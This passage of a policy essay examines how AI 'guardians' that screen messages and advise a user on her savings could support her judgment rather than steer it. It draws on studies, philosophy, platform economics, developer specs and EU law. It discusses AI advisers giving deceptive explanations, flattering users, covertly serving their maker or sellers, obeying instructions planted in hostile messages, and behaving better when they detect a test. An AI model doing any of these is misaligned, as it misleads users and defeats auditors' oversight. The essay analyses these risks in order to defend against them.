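### Advice she can ignore and removals she can undo

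The simplest design only adds a note that the woman can ignore. The guardian hides nothing, which resolves the worry about narrowing and much of the worry about paternalism, but does little to prevent steering. The wardens' advice wasn't binding either, yet it changed a great many decisions, some for the worse. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility ratings even when the AI was wrong and they had been right.

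If the guardian also removes messages, a log lets the user undo its mistakes. Each entry would give the sender, the subject, the rule behind the removal and a button to restore the message. The log helps against narrowing only if she opens it and finds the mistakes. Suppose the guardian removes 600 messages a month, including 12 honest ones removed by mistake. If she checks 20 entries at random, she has about a one in three chance of finding any of the 12. If the guardian lists the 20 removals it was least sure about first, and half of its mistakes are among them, she finds six by checking those 20.

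The other six are mistakes the guardian made confidently, and the consumer campaigner's letter may well be one of them. Sorting by doubt would always leave these at the bottom of the log, so the guardian should also add some entries at random. If it adds ten a month from the remaining 580, she has roughly a 70% chance of finding at least one confident mistake within a year. The message may be out of date by then, but she can still correct the rule that caught it.

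Marchal and colleagues propose a more detailed log for exchanges between AI systems. When one agent queries another, the log would record the exact query, the first agent's credentials and purpose, the reply, and a summary of how the second agent produced it. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a "verifier" agent could examine both records. The woman probably wouldn't read this log, but her son could give it to someone who would.

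### Reasons she can check

Marchal and colleagues also want AI agents to be *falsifiable*, meaning that they state claims in a way that would let somebody prove them wrong. They don't think a link to a source is enough, because it doesn't show how the agent got from the source to its conclusion. They want something like the methods section of a scientific paper, which lets readers judge whether the conclusion is sound.

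A user can better judge a guardian's warning for herself if it gives her something to check. "This fund looks risky" doesn't do that. A more useful warning would be "The fund's own fee document lists a charge of 1.8% a year, and a similar fund charges 0.2%. This warning no longer applies if the bank refunds the difference." She could then check the fee document to see whether the guardian was wrong, and disregard the warning if she got the refund.

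Reasons can also make a dishonest guardian more persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs*, Danry and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 observations from 589 people. An AI's deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, and distorted their beliefs about headlines more than a wrong label of "true" or "false" did on its own. So a guardian that gives reasons is safer than one that gives only verdicts if, and only if, somebody checks the reasons. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise logically invalid arguments, which would help them catch bad reasoning but not false premises.

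A guardian's account of its own workings is harder to check than its claims about a fund, because the account may be a rationalisation, as researchers in Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* project also argue. For many warnings this hardly matters. If the fee really is 1.8%, the woman has a good reason for caution whatever happened inside the guardian. It matters more when she wants to know what the guardian left out, since she can't learn that from the fee document.

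The sources may also be unreliable, especially if other AI systems wrote them. Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them, and AI systems could check claims against them. The researchers also suggest displaying statements based on peer-reviewed consensus differently from those an AI has pieced together from blogs.

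A sanctuary would help the woman understand how inflation works, but it wouldn't have information about last week's fund. For that, she needs something closer to a financial regulator's register. Whoever decides what enters a sanctuary also gains influence over every guardian that relies on it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures, so several sanctuaries run by different people would be safer than one.

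### Questions in place of verdicts

A guardian can leave more of the reasoning to its user by asking questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge the logic of socially divisive statements. Some got no feedback, some got explanations from an AI system, and some got relevant information in the form of questions. The people who got questions were best at recognising flawed logic, even though the AI's explanations were always correct. The MIT Media Lab also reports that the questions made people want to check more sources.

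This method suits errors in logic because a reader can find them by thinking about the statement. The woman could do so when asked, "Does it follow from rising prices that all your savings belong in one fund?" But she can't work out the bank's commission by thinking, so the guardian should tell her about it.

Experts may find questions less useful. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (2026), Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues showed six spine specialists a system that displayed questions beside its predictions for three back-pain treatments. The specialists mostly thought the questions wouldn't help them reflect, because they already considered those points or thought them minor. But they saw a use for reminders at the end of a long day, and for questions that helped beginners understand the system. They wanted questions that fitted the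 case, raised something they wouldn't normally consider and came at the right moment. They also wanted to be able to answer and act on them without too much effort.

The question "Have you thought about the risks?" would fail most of those tests, but "Which bills will you pay from this money next year?" would probably pass.

Questions can contain false claims too. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few referred to measurements that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A guardian that asked "Does the fund's recent fine worry you?" would imply that the fund had been fined, even if it hadn't. It should need a source for any claim implied by its questions.

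Lim and colleagues built a browser extension that combines several of these ideas. It highlights fallacies in online comments, suggests searches with short summaries of the results, and offers questions to think about. It avoids ruling on whether a comment is true, and it displays its average accuracy at detecting fallacies, which is 84%. The 18 people who tried it read more attentively but also more cynically. The study didn't test them on sound comments, so it's hard to know whether their discernment improved. Lim and colleagues also discuss the risks that readers will be overloaded, rely too much on the tool, or trust whatever it hasn't highlighted.

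### A tutor who doesn't argue for a side

Koralus thinks a question can manipulate people even when it contains nothing false. He imagines ordering dinner through an app in a hurry. He would normally pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice after thinking it over. But the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and fear of missing out leads him to a meal he wouldn't have chosen on reflection, even though the app didn't lie or remove any options.

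Koralus's standard for good influence is *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means relating to questions). A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. People should respond to questions that come up, but they needn't hunt for every possible one, which would paralyse them. Communities of inquirers gradually learn which questions matter in a subject, and Koralus calls a structured set of these questions an *inquiry complex*. For savings, it might include when the woman will need the money, how much she could bear to lose, what the fund costs and who profits.

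His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student knows the main views and questions but doesn't try to win her over. The tutor's own opinion influences which questions come up, but the student may never learn what it is, and she can still end up disagreeing with it.

He uses this to derive criteria for AI systems that support inquiry. They should help users reach equilibrium with as little mental effort as possible, using questions suited to each user and to the communities they want to join. They must be private enough to protect freedom of thought, because people who fear being watched may censor their own thinking. They must also resist hidden instructions and impersonation, and should learn from other systems only with permission. Users should control how their systems work and be able to replace parts or switch to a competitor.

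Choosing the questions is the hard part, because the choice can itself steer the user. Koralus says the system must be seeking the truth, but the woman can't confirm that by looking at it. She could compare its questions with another guardian's or her son's.

Koralus also wants systems secure enough that users needn't second-guess what they produce. It is reasonable to demand protection against tampering, but users who stopped questioning a guardian's conclusions in general would lose much of the benefit of falsifiability.

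### Deciding before the guardian answers

People may pay little attention even to good reasons if they get the answer at the same time. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which is designing a system so that people have to think before they take its advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

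Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. These three obstacles had similar effects. The results below, for 199 people, cover only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
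| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced blind agreement without lowering overall accuracy, but people still accepted nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they would have done much better without it.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the obstacles clearly helped only the people who enjoy it. The researchers worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. But when the AI was wrong, the gains in picking the right ingredient were nearly equal: from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others. The obstacles also made people who enjoy thinking less keen to use the system often, with their ratings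 falling from 3.75 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, while the others' ratings didn't clearly change.

A study of 21 people, described by Microsoft, is closer to the woman's situation. Participants made simulated investments with two tools. One recommended investments, and the other asked people to explain their own plan and then commented on it. Explaining first led to more diversified portfolios and felt more supportive of people's reasoning, but it took more effort. The recommendations contained more ideas that people hadn't thought of. Microsoft's researchers suggest alternating between the two approaches. A guardian could do that by asking for the woman's view first and then adding one option she hadn't mentioned.

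### Rules in her own words

Forethought describes a feed that accepts requests such as "I'm looking to be challenged today". A guardian could similarly accept standing rules. Letting the user write these rules addresses the worry about paternalism, but the guardian can misread them. Given the rule "Hide anything that pressures me to invest", it might hide a letter from her pension provider about a real deadline. Before adopting the rule, the guardian could test it on last month's mail and show her that it would have hidden 14 messages, including two from the provider. She could then reword the rule.

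*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a system that answers websites' routine consent requests according to a user's privacy profile. It passes uncertain or risky cases to the user, explaining what is unclear and why it matters to them. Users can also review each automatic choice, along with the reasons for it, and override it. Freiberger would start with a short self-assessment, because a long set-up questionnaire drives new users away.

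This proposal is untested, and it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Marchal and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident, so the agent may consult the user too rarely. Freiberger adds that sellers' incentives could lead the agent to serve sellers rather than the user. A privacy guardian also has to collect sensitive information about its user, which Freiberger proposes storing on the user's device.

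### Stronger action in emergencies

A guardian that may hold a payment in an emergency should show the woman that the payment is on hold, why, and until when. When the hold ends, she would confirm or cancel the payment. Forethought suggests a similar cooling-off period for angry emails.

The main danger is that the guardian treats more and more cases as urgent. Users will blame its maker more for one missed fraud than for ten needless delays, so the maker has a reason to hold too many payments. A running count, such as "Nine payments held this year, one of them a fraud", would help the woman decide whether to raise the limit at which holds begin. Somebody who wanted to cause trouble could also try to trigger a hold, perhaps on the day she has to pay a deposit on a flat. She needs a way to release a payment early, for example by ringing her bank on a number she already has.

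### Help that fades as skill grows

A guardian could reduce dependence by gradually doing less. A classroom experiment suggests that AI can build judgment when it makes people do the thinking themselves. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) compared three groups of students. One group investigated climate change with an AI system that questioned them and asked them to justify and verify their claims, another did the same investigation without AI, and the third had ordinary lessons. All three groups started at about the same level, and the students with AI improved their decision-making most. The researchers think a chatbot that handed over polished answers would probably have had the opposite effect, but they did not test one.

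The guardian might begin with full notes, later give only hints, and eventually just ask the woman what she thinks. It could also train her to spot manipulation. The pooled inoculation experiments found that training can improve discernment, and exercises with feedback seem to help. But Lim and colleagues point to evidence that the benefit fades unless people refresh their training, so the guardian should bring back the notes if her skill slips.

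With the user's permission, the guardian could send her practice messages, half of them fraudulent, and drop its notes once she had judged 18 out of 20 correctly. Someone who is right only 75% of the time would pass that test by luck about 9% of the time, so the practice would have to continue. Real frauds may also look nothing like the exercises. For both reasons, the guardian should keep checking for serious fraud in the background after it drops its notes. A user whose memory is failing may not want lessons, and her guardian shouldn't insist on them.

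### Does the right to overrule mean anything?

All these designs let the woman overrule the guardian, but that right does little for her if she never uses it well. She may accept whatever the default is, grow tired of warnings or be unable to judge the guardian's reasons.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It affects experts too, and Fischer and colleagues cite several studies in which clinicians accepted wrong recommendations. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to help their overseers stay aware of this tendency. Awareness may not be enough, since a general warning about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's opinions.

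Each warning also takes attention away from the others. Freiberger blames manipulative consent requests on websites for people's habit of accepting them. The team at Microsoft says that people get frustrated when there is too much friction and ignore it when there is too little. Suppose a guardian sends 20 warnings a month and detects every fraud, but its user reads only 30% of the warnings. A more selective guardian might send four a month and detect 80% of frauds. If she reads 90% of those warnings, she learns of 72% of the frauds instead of 30%, even though this guardian detects fewer.

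Users may dislike the designs that help them most. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people were best at catching the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that competes for users will be tempted to remove the obstacles that help them catch mistakes.

The experiment also raises doubts about leaving the final judgment with people. A participant who obeyed the AI every time would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had to think first. But the best answer for each meal didn't depend on who was eating. Whether the woman should invest depends partly on what she wants the money for, and she knows that better than the guardian. Obedience also helps only if the adviser is accurate and honest, and the right to overrule is meant to protect people when it isn't.

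A user who rarely overrules her guardian may still be in control, if she overrules it when it is wrong. If the guardian is wrong 2% of the time, she should overrule it about 2% of the time.

### Measuring control

A simple measure is how often users overrule wrong advice, minus how often they overrule right advice. A user who always obeys scores zero, and so does one who rejects advice at random.

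The obstacles in the meal experiment seem to have sharpened people's judgment of the AI's advice, based on a rough estimate from the published averages. When people saw the advice immediately, they overruled it 36% of the time if it was wrong and about 28% of the time if it was right. With an obstacle, those figures rose to 52% and about 33%. If the obstacles had only made people more stubborn, and their judgments followed bell curves, they would have overruled right advice about 43% of the time instead of about 33%.

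However, about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion after an obstacle picked another wrong ingredient, so a tester should also record whether users end up with a better decision.

Testers would need to know which advice was wrong. In ordinary life they often won't, so they could plant mistakes in a guardian's advice, with users' consent and no real money at stake. One user can't supply enough evidence quickly, because after 20 pieces of wrong advice and 20 of right advice, chance alone could move her score by about 30 points in either direction. The average across a thousand users would be much more reliable, although a maker could inflate it by planting obvious mistakes.

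Users' performance with the guardian off is equally important. Trattner proposes later tests without AI, which would measure this if they included both honest and hostile messages. Marchal and colleagues warn that a loss of skill may take years to appear, by which time the technology will have changed. Regular short tests would at least give an early sign.

Other signs are easier to collect, such as whether users ever restore a message from the log, whether changing a rule changes what they see, and whether they can explain a decision without repeating the guardian's note. Following Koralus, a tester could also ask someone who disagrees with a user's recent decision to question the user about it, and see whether the user stands by it.

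Satisfaction and trust are poor measures of whether a design leaves the final judgment with the user. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice but no more likely to follow its right advice. Fischer and colleagues propose a questionnaire about whether a system helped people compare options or notice their own assumptions. This is a more direct measure, but it still needs validation, and people can be mistaken about how hard they thought.

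### From the bank's message to a decision

Suppose the woman has £40,000 in her deposit account and has given her guardian three rules. It must never hide messages from her bank. When anyone urges her to move more than £1,000, it must ask what she thinks before telling her what it found. It must delay by a day any first payment of more than £1,000 to a new account.

A chatbot sends a user a message urging her to move all her savings into one fund, "ideally this week". Her guardian shows the message in full and in its usual place, with a small label that reads "Asks you to move savings. Not checked yet." When she opens it, the guardian asks what she is inclined to do and why. She types that she might move half because inflation worries her.

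The guardian shows her what it found only after that. The fund's fee document lists a charge of 1.8% a year, or £720 on £40,000, while a similar fund from another company charges 0.2%, or £80. The bank earns a commission. The chatbot is right about inflation. With prices rising 3% a year and her account paying 2%, her savings lose about £400 a year in buying power. The guardian links to each source and says it couldn't find out whether the bank had tuned the chatbot to sell this fund.

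It then asks which of this money she will need in the next five years. She needs £12,000 for a new roof and wants £10,000 for emergencies, which leaves £18,000. She asks what would happen to £10,000 in the cheaper fund if it lost a third of its value, and decides she could accept losing £3,300. She also asks the chatbot why it recommended the more expensive fund, and it repeats that she should act this week.

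On Wednesday she transfers £10,000 to the cheaper fund. The company is new to her, so the guardian holds the payment and shows her when the hold will end. It adds no new arguments. On Thursday she confirms the payment, although the guardian had predicted from her record that she would leave her savings where they were.

She could have bypassed most of this by typing "don't know" and tapping through the rest. The guardian shouldn't block her until she gives a better answer, but it can record that she skipped the question and offer to ask it again before the hold ends. The guardian could also have been wrong. If the fee document was out of date and the bank's fund now also charged 0.2%, she would have had to open the link and notice the date to catch the error. If she missed it, she would still have bought a similar fund with the same fee.

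In December the guardian reports whether its claims about the fees and the commission have held up. It doesn't judge her decision by the fund's price, because the fund can make or lose money whether or not the decision was sound.

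## Who should set a guardian's rules and be able to change them?

The retired woman's guardian followed three rules that she had chosen, and it served her well. But the company that runs the guardian could replace those rules at any time. The guardian might then hide messages from her bank, or soften its warnings about a fund whose managers have begun to pay the company. Political philosophers disagree about whether the company's power to do such things reduces her freedom if the company is decent and never does them.

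### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, think a company with arbitrary power over a guardian's user makes her less free, even if it never uses that power. They understand political liberty as "non-domination or independence from arbitrary power", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them, holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

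A guardian's maker meets two of Pettit's conditions almost automatically. It can interfere because it sends out the updates, and it can do so in choices that are the woman's to make, such as what to read and whom to trust with her savings. The remaining condition is that the power be arbitrary, which depends on whether anything forces the maker to respect her interests.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nearly everyone would be unfree, since our neighbours could always gang up on us. The objection is fair, but the woman can't estimate the probability, because it depends on who owns the company in five years and how badly they need money. She may also change her behaviour to be safe. If she knew the company could read and reorder her mail, she might hesitate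 to write to a campaigner who had criticised it.

Domination also comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a person can suffer it even if nobody has total power over her. So it is enough to compare how much unchecked power each arrangement leaves, and with whom, without having to find a guardian that is entirely free of outside power.

*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea to the algorithms people already use. These algorithms can influence what people think and do without their noticing, and people have little power over the algorithms. Technology executives also gain influence over elections, and states struggle to hold them accountable because their companies operate across borders and change their products quickly. A widely used guardian would raise both problems.

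### Lang and Queloz on personal advisers

The philosophers Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz have argued about this question as it applies to AI advisers. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025) proposes a *personalised AI adviser* that would help people live by their own values instead of promoting a fixed set. It would keep one model of who the user is now and another of who she wants to become, and suggest ways to narrow the gap.

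People's ambitions change, so the adviser needs to know which changes to follow. If the woman has spent forty years refusing to invest and now wants to, she may have reconsidered, or she may be giving in to pressure. Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser points out conflicts between her stated values, her ambitions and her behaviour, and the two of them work out whether she has lapsed or changed her mind. He thinks taking part in the reasoning should protect her values from being hijacked.

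Queloz's commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), starts from Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which holds that a free society should prevent the worst evils before it pursues the greatest goods. The worst evil here is that someone powerful uses the adviser to manipulate its users. Co-reasoning is a weak protection because the user and the adviser aren't equals. If they disagree about what the user values, the adviser can always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", which the user may find hard to resist. Queloz wants three political constraints: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers run on, and advisers should recognise civic burdens that nobody can turn into a personal project.

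Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*. He argues that a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence it only through the basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change that its designers must build in, and could disclose. But he concedes that verifying that an adviser isn't a Trojan horse for somebody else's values is a separate and "tricky" problem. He also accepts that preventing domination comes first and that the public should be able to contest the norms, though he has reservations about how far democratic control should go.

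Lang's main safeguard won't work for a guardian, because a guardian has to take in information that the user didn't supply. It has to read what strangers send, look up fee documents and learn about new kinds of fraud. Its maker also has to update it. So the problem that Lang sets aside as separate is the central one for guardians.

Lang is less troubled by the 132 occasions. He thinks the woman should take the adviser's evidence as seriously as she would the same pattern reported by thirty friends and relatives or found in her own diaries. But thirty friends don't have a common owner, and she can reread her diaries. An adviser that quotes 132 cautious remarks may have left out 90 occasions on which she wondered about investing. That would be like the chatbot showing her the best of five reports, except that the evidence would be about her. She could protect herself only by searching the whole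 record.

Queloz and Lang also disagree about politics. Queloz fears that personal advisers will turn injustices into problems that each person manages alone. Suppose the bank pushes its expensive fund on a million customers, and guardians quietly talk most of them out of it. Each of those customers has solved her own problem, and nobody complains to the regulator. Lang answers that an adviser that pressed political concerns on its user would no longer be personalised. A guardian could avoid both dangers by telling the customer that many others received the same message and offering once to help her report it.

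### If a platform runs the guardian

If nobody intervenes, a company that people already depend on will probably set a guardian's rules. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, compare intermediaries by whether they represent one side or mediate between two, whose interests they advance, and how far they determine what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents her client, whereas today's large platforms mediate between buyers and sellers, or readers and writers, while pursuing their own interests and writing the rules. eBay, for example, prohibits users from sharing contact details and detects attempts to do so.

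*Platform agents* would extend this arrangement to AI assistants. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to dominate because platforms already have the users, the data and the money. Current targeted advertising mostly has marginal effects, based on statistical patterns among millions of people, whereas a platform agent would draw on about as much knowledge of its user as a close friend has. The user would also find it hard to switch, because a rival agent would start with no knowledge of her.

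But a platform's interests don't always conflict with its users'. If the woman's bank supplied her guardian, the bank would have good reason to catch criminals posing as it, and its fraud data might make it better at this than an independent guardian. It would have much less reason to tell her about the commission on its own fund. It might make sense for her to let the bank screen for impostors and have someone else check what the bank itself tells her.

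### What the developers promise

A smaller company could build a guardian on a model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Both publish rules for how their models should behave, which cover some of what a guardian's user would care about.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists manipulation, flattery and fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive, and describes paternalism as disrespectful. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and considers reliance acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. This is close to the test that distinguished the woman who forgot how to look up commissions from the one who could no longer decide about her savings.

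Anthropic also tells Claude to treat any instructions inside an email or document as information, not as commands. A guardian needs this rule when a hostile message contains an instruction to let it through.

However, the woman would not be in charge. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within limits the operator sets. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction without being told why, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and users may be unable to see the instruction. Anthropic gives users some protections that operators can't override. But "Don't discuss competitors' funds" sounds like an ordinary business instruction, and a guardian that followed it could cost the woman £640 a year.

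OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the 2024 version, which would have made it awkward for a guardian to write a rebuttal. A later version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, has a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Another rule, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

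OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that they don't "quietly drift". This protects the user if she gives the instruction, but a guardian's maker could give an explicit instruction that she can't see. OpenAI promises never to use hidden system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise wouldn't bind another company that built a guardian on an OpenAI model. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

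These documents are more than most software companies offer, and outsiders can judge the developers' conduct against them. OpenAI argues that publishing rules constrains change because any change has to be explicit, and it has released tests for comparing its models' behaviour with the rules. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and a model built for guardians might be one of them.

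The republican objection is that each company can rewrite its own promises. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but objects that Anthropic doesn't address who has to approve amendments. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, asks what happens when Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to an information environment that people can trust. A guardian would face that conflict whenever its user received an honest article criticising its model's developer.

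### What European law would cover

A government could restrain these companies, and the European Union has gone further in doing so than the United States. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

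These bans would apply to both the bank's chatbot and a guardian, but they are aimed at serious cases. A chatbot that tricked her out of all her savings would probably qualify, whereas a guardian that made her slightly too nervous about investing would not, even if it did the same to millions of people.

The Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms recommend content. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use and any options users have for changing them. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling and pay for an independent audit every year. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public. A guardian that sorts one person's private mail doesn't do that, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to it.

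Data protection law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere. The right covers data they provided, which regulators interpret to include records of what they did, but not conclusions a company has drawn from those records.

| Duty in EU law | A guardian built into a very large platform's feed | An independent guardian for private mail |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cause serious harm by manipulation | Yes | Yes |
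| Explain how it ranks content | Yes | Probably not |
| Offer a ranking without profiling | Yes | Probably not |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Yes | Probably not |
| Hand over the data its user provided | Yes | Yes, if the company holds any |

Lawmakers couldn't close the gap just by extending the platform rules to guardians, because a guardian without a profile of its user would be of little use to her. It would be better to require the guardian to show her the unfiltered mail whenever she asks.

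Kapoor and colleagues mention both Acts as models but think similar federal AI legislation is highly unlikely in the United States. They are also wary of giving a state too much control, and point out that Chinese AI models must follow rules issued by the Communist Party. A government that could change every guardian's rules could hide criticism of itself from the whole country. It is safer for the state to limit what companies may do with a guardian than to decide what the guardian should hide.

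### Agents that answer to the user

Kapoor and colleagues would rather give the power to users. They propose *agent advocates* that would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client, and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could browse a platform for the user and bring back what she wanted without the tracking and advertisements.

Kapoor and colleagues make three demands. The first is broad public access to computing power and to capable AI models that no platform owns. A small company could build an advocate on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but those companies might later change their strategy. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and public investment in developing them. Existing open models aren't enough, since their licences may forbid using them to draw revenue away from the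 company that released them.

The second demand is for open standards that let agents from different makers work together safely. Each agent would carry credentials stating what it can do, who is accountable for it, and perhaps that it has a duty to put its user first. Clearinghouses, like the systems that process card payments, would be used to monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

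The third is market regulation. Platforms have a strong incentive to lock advocates out, so regulators might forbid them to block AI agents from their websites and apps, or even require them to provide a direct connection for authorised agents. Without such a rule, the bank could stop the woman's guardian from reading its chatbot's messages. The bank would have a legitimate reason, since letting outside software into banking apps is risky, but credentials would help address that risk.

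Open weights solve only part of Lang's verification problem. If the woman's guardian runs on a downloaded model, nobody can secretly change that model, which removes a good deal of arbitrary power. But nobody can read through the model's billions of numbers to find out whether its developer trained it to favour certain funds. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are far from knowing how to ensure an agent's loyalty.

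Cost is a more immediate obstacle. At the lowest price in Forethought's estimate, checking two hours of reading a day would cost about $60 a month. A platform could offer its own guardian for free and recover the money through advertising or commissions. Kapoor and colleagues admit that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, that companies that start by building advocates may later switch sides, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They argue that AI agents have a better chance because an agent can combine feeds from several platforms or run a group chat across different messaging services, which gives people less reason to stay with any one platform.

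User control also creates a security problem. If the woman can change any rule, so can a fraudster who talks her into it, or a relative who knows her password. A guardian could delay changes that weaken its protection and apply stricter rules immediately. She would also have to keep the software up to date, or trust someone to do it for her. And if she has to decide everything, she faces one side of a dilemma Koralus describes, in which people are either overwhelmed by complex decisions or let someone else control how their choices are presented. Most people will use the guardian's default settings, so whoever writes them will keep much of the power over its rules.

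Other users choose a guardian because it flatters them. The Living Library describes a theoretical model of an AI adviser with an incentive to tell people what they would like to believe. In the model, people who understand this incentive can discount the slant, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. People who underestimate the incentive mistake flattery for information, and their beliefs become distorted. Better-informed people also get better advice, which leaves less-informed users, who most need an honest guardian, the least likely to have one.

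Competition could make this worse if guardians competed to be agreeable. People are free to choose newspapers and friends who flatter them, so this risk doesn't justify taking away their choice of guardian. It is a reason to show people independent test results when they choose one, including how often each guardian tells users the truth when they don't want to hear it.

### Making it possible to leave

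A company that keeps the power to rewrite its guardian's rules will use it more carefully if users can easily leave. To leave easily, the woman must be able to take her settings with her. Her three rules are easy to move because they are written in ordinary language. Her five years of corrections are harder to move, and the legal right to take data elsewhere may not cover what the guardian has inferred from them. The company should let her export each message whose handling she corrected, along with what she wanted done with it, so that a new guardian could learn from the same examples. She could then run both guardians on her mail for a month and look at the messages they treated differently before deciding whether to switch.

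A user also needs other guardians she can switch to. If five companies built their guardians on the same model, all five would make much the same mistakes. And all five would be useless if her bank and email provider admitted only their own guardians.

Yet nobody leaves a company over interference she hasn't noticed. Suppose a guardian wrongly removes 5% of honest messages that criticise other companies, but 10% of those that criticise its maker. An auditor would need to send about 430 messages of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the woman gets five messages a year that criticise the maker, she would need 86 years to collect that many, and she would also have to find the ones the guardian removed. Only someone who can test a guardian on a large scale is likely to detect such a difference.

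The auditors shouldn't depend on the maker for their next contract. They should test without warning, because a maker could design its guardian to behave better whenever the guardian detected a test. They should test again after major updates. With users' permission, they could replay real mail, which would be harder to detect as a test than invented messages.

If a guardian's maker published its filtering rules, a user would know what she was agreeing to, and auditors could test the guardian against them. Manipulators would read the rules too, so the maker could publish what kinds of messages the guardian hides, why, and how often it is wrong, but show the exact warning signs it looks for only to auditors. The maker should also keep old versions of the rules public and announce changes in advance. A user who had a month's notice that her guardian would start hiding investment advice could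 refuse the change or switch to a competitor before it took effect. Users need protection from new kinds of fraud sooner than that, so the maker might add warnings immediately, but it should get a user's consent before the guardian hides anything new.
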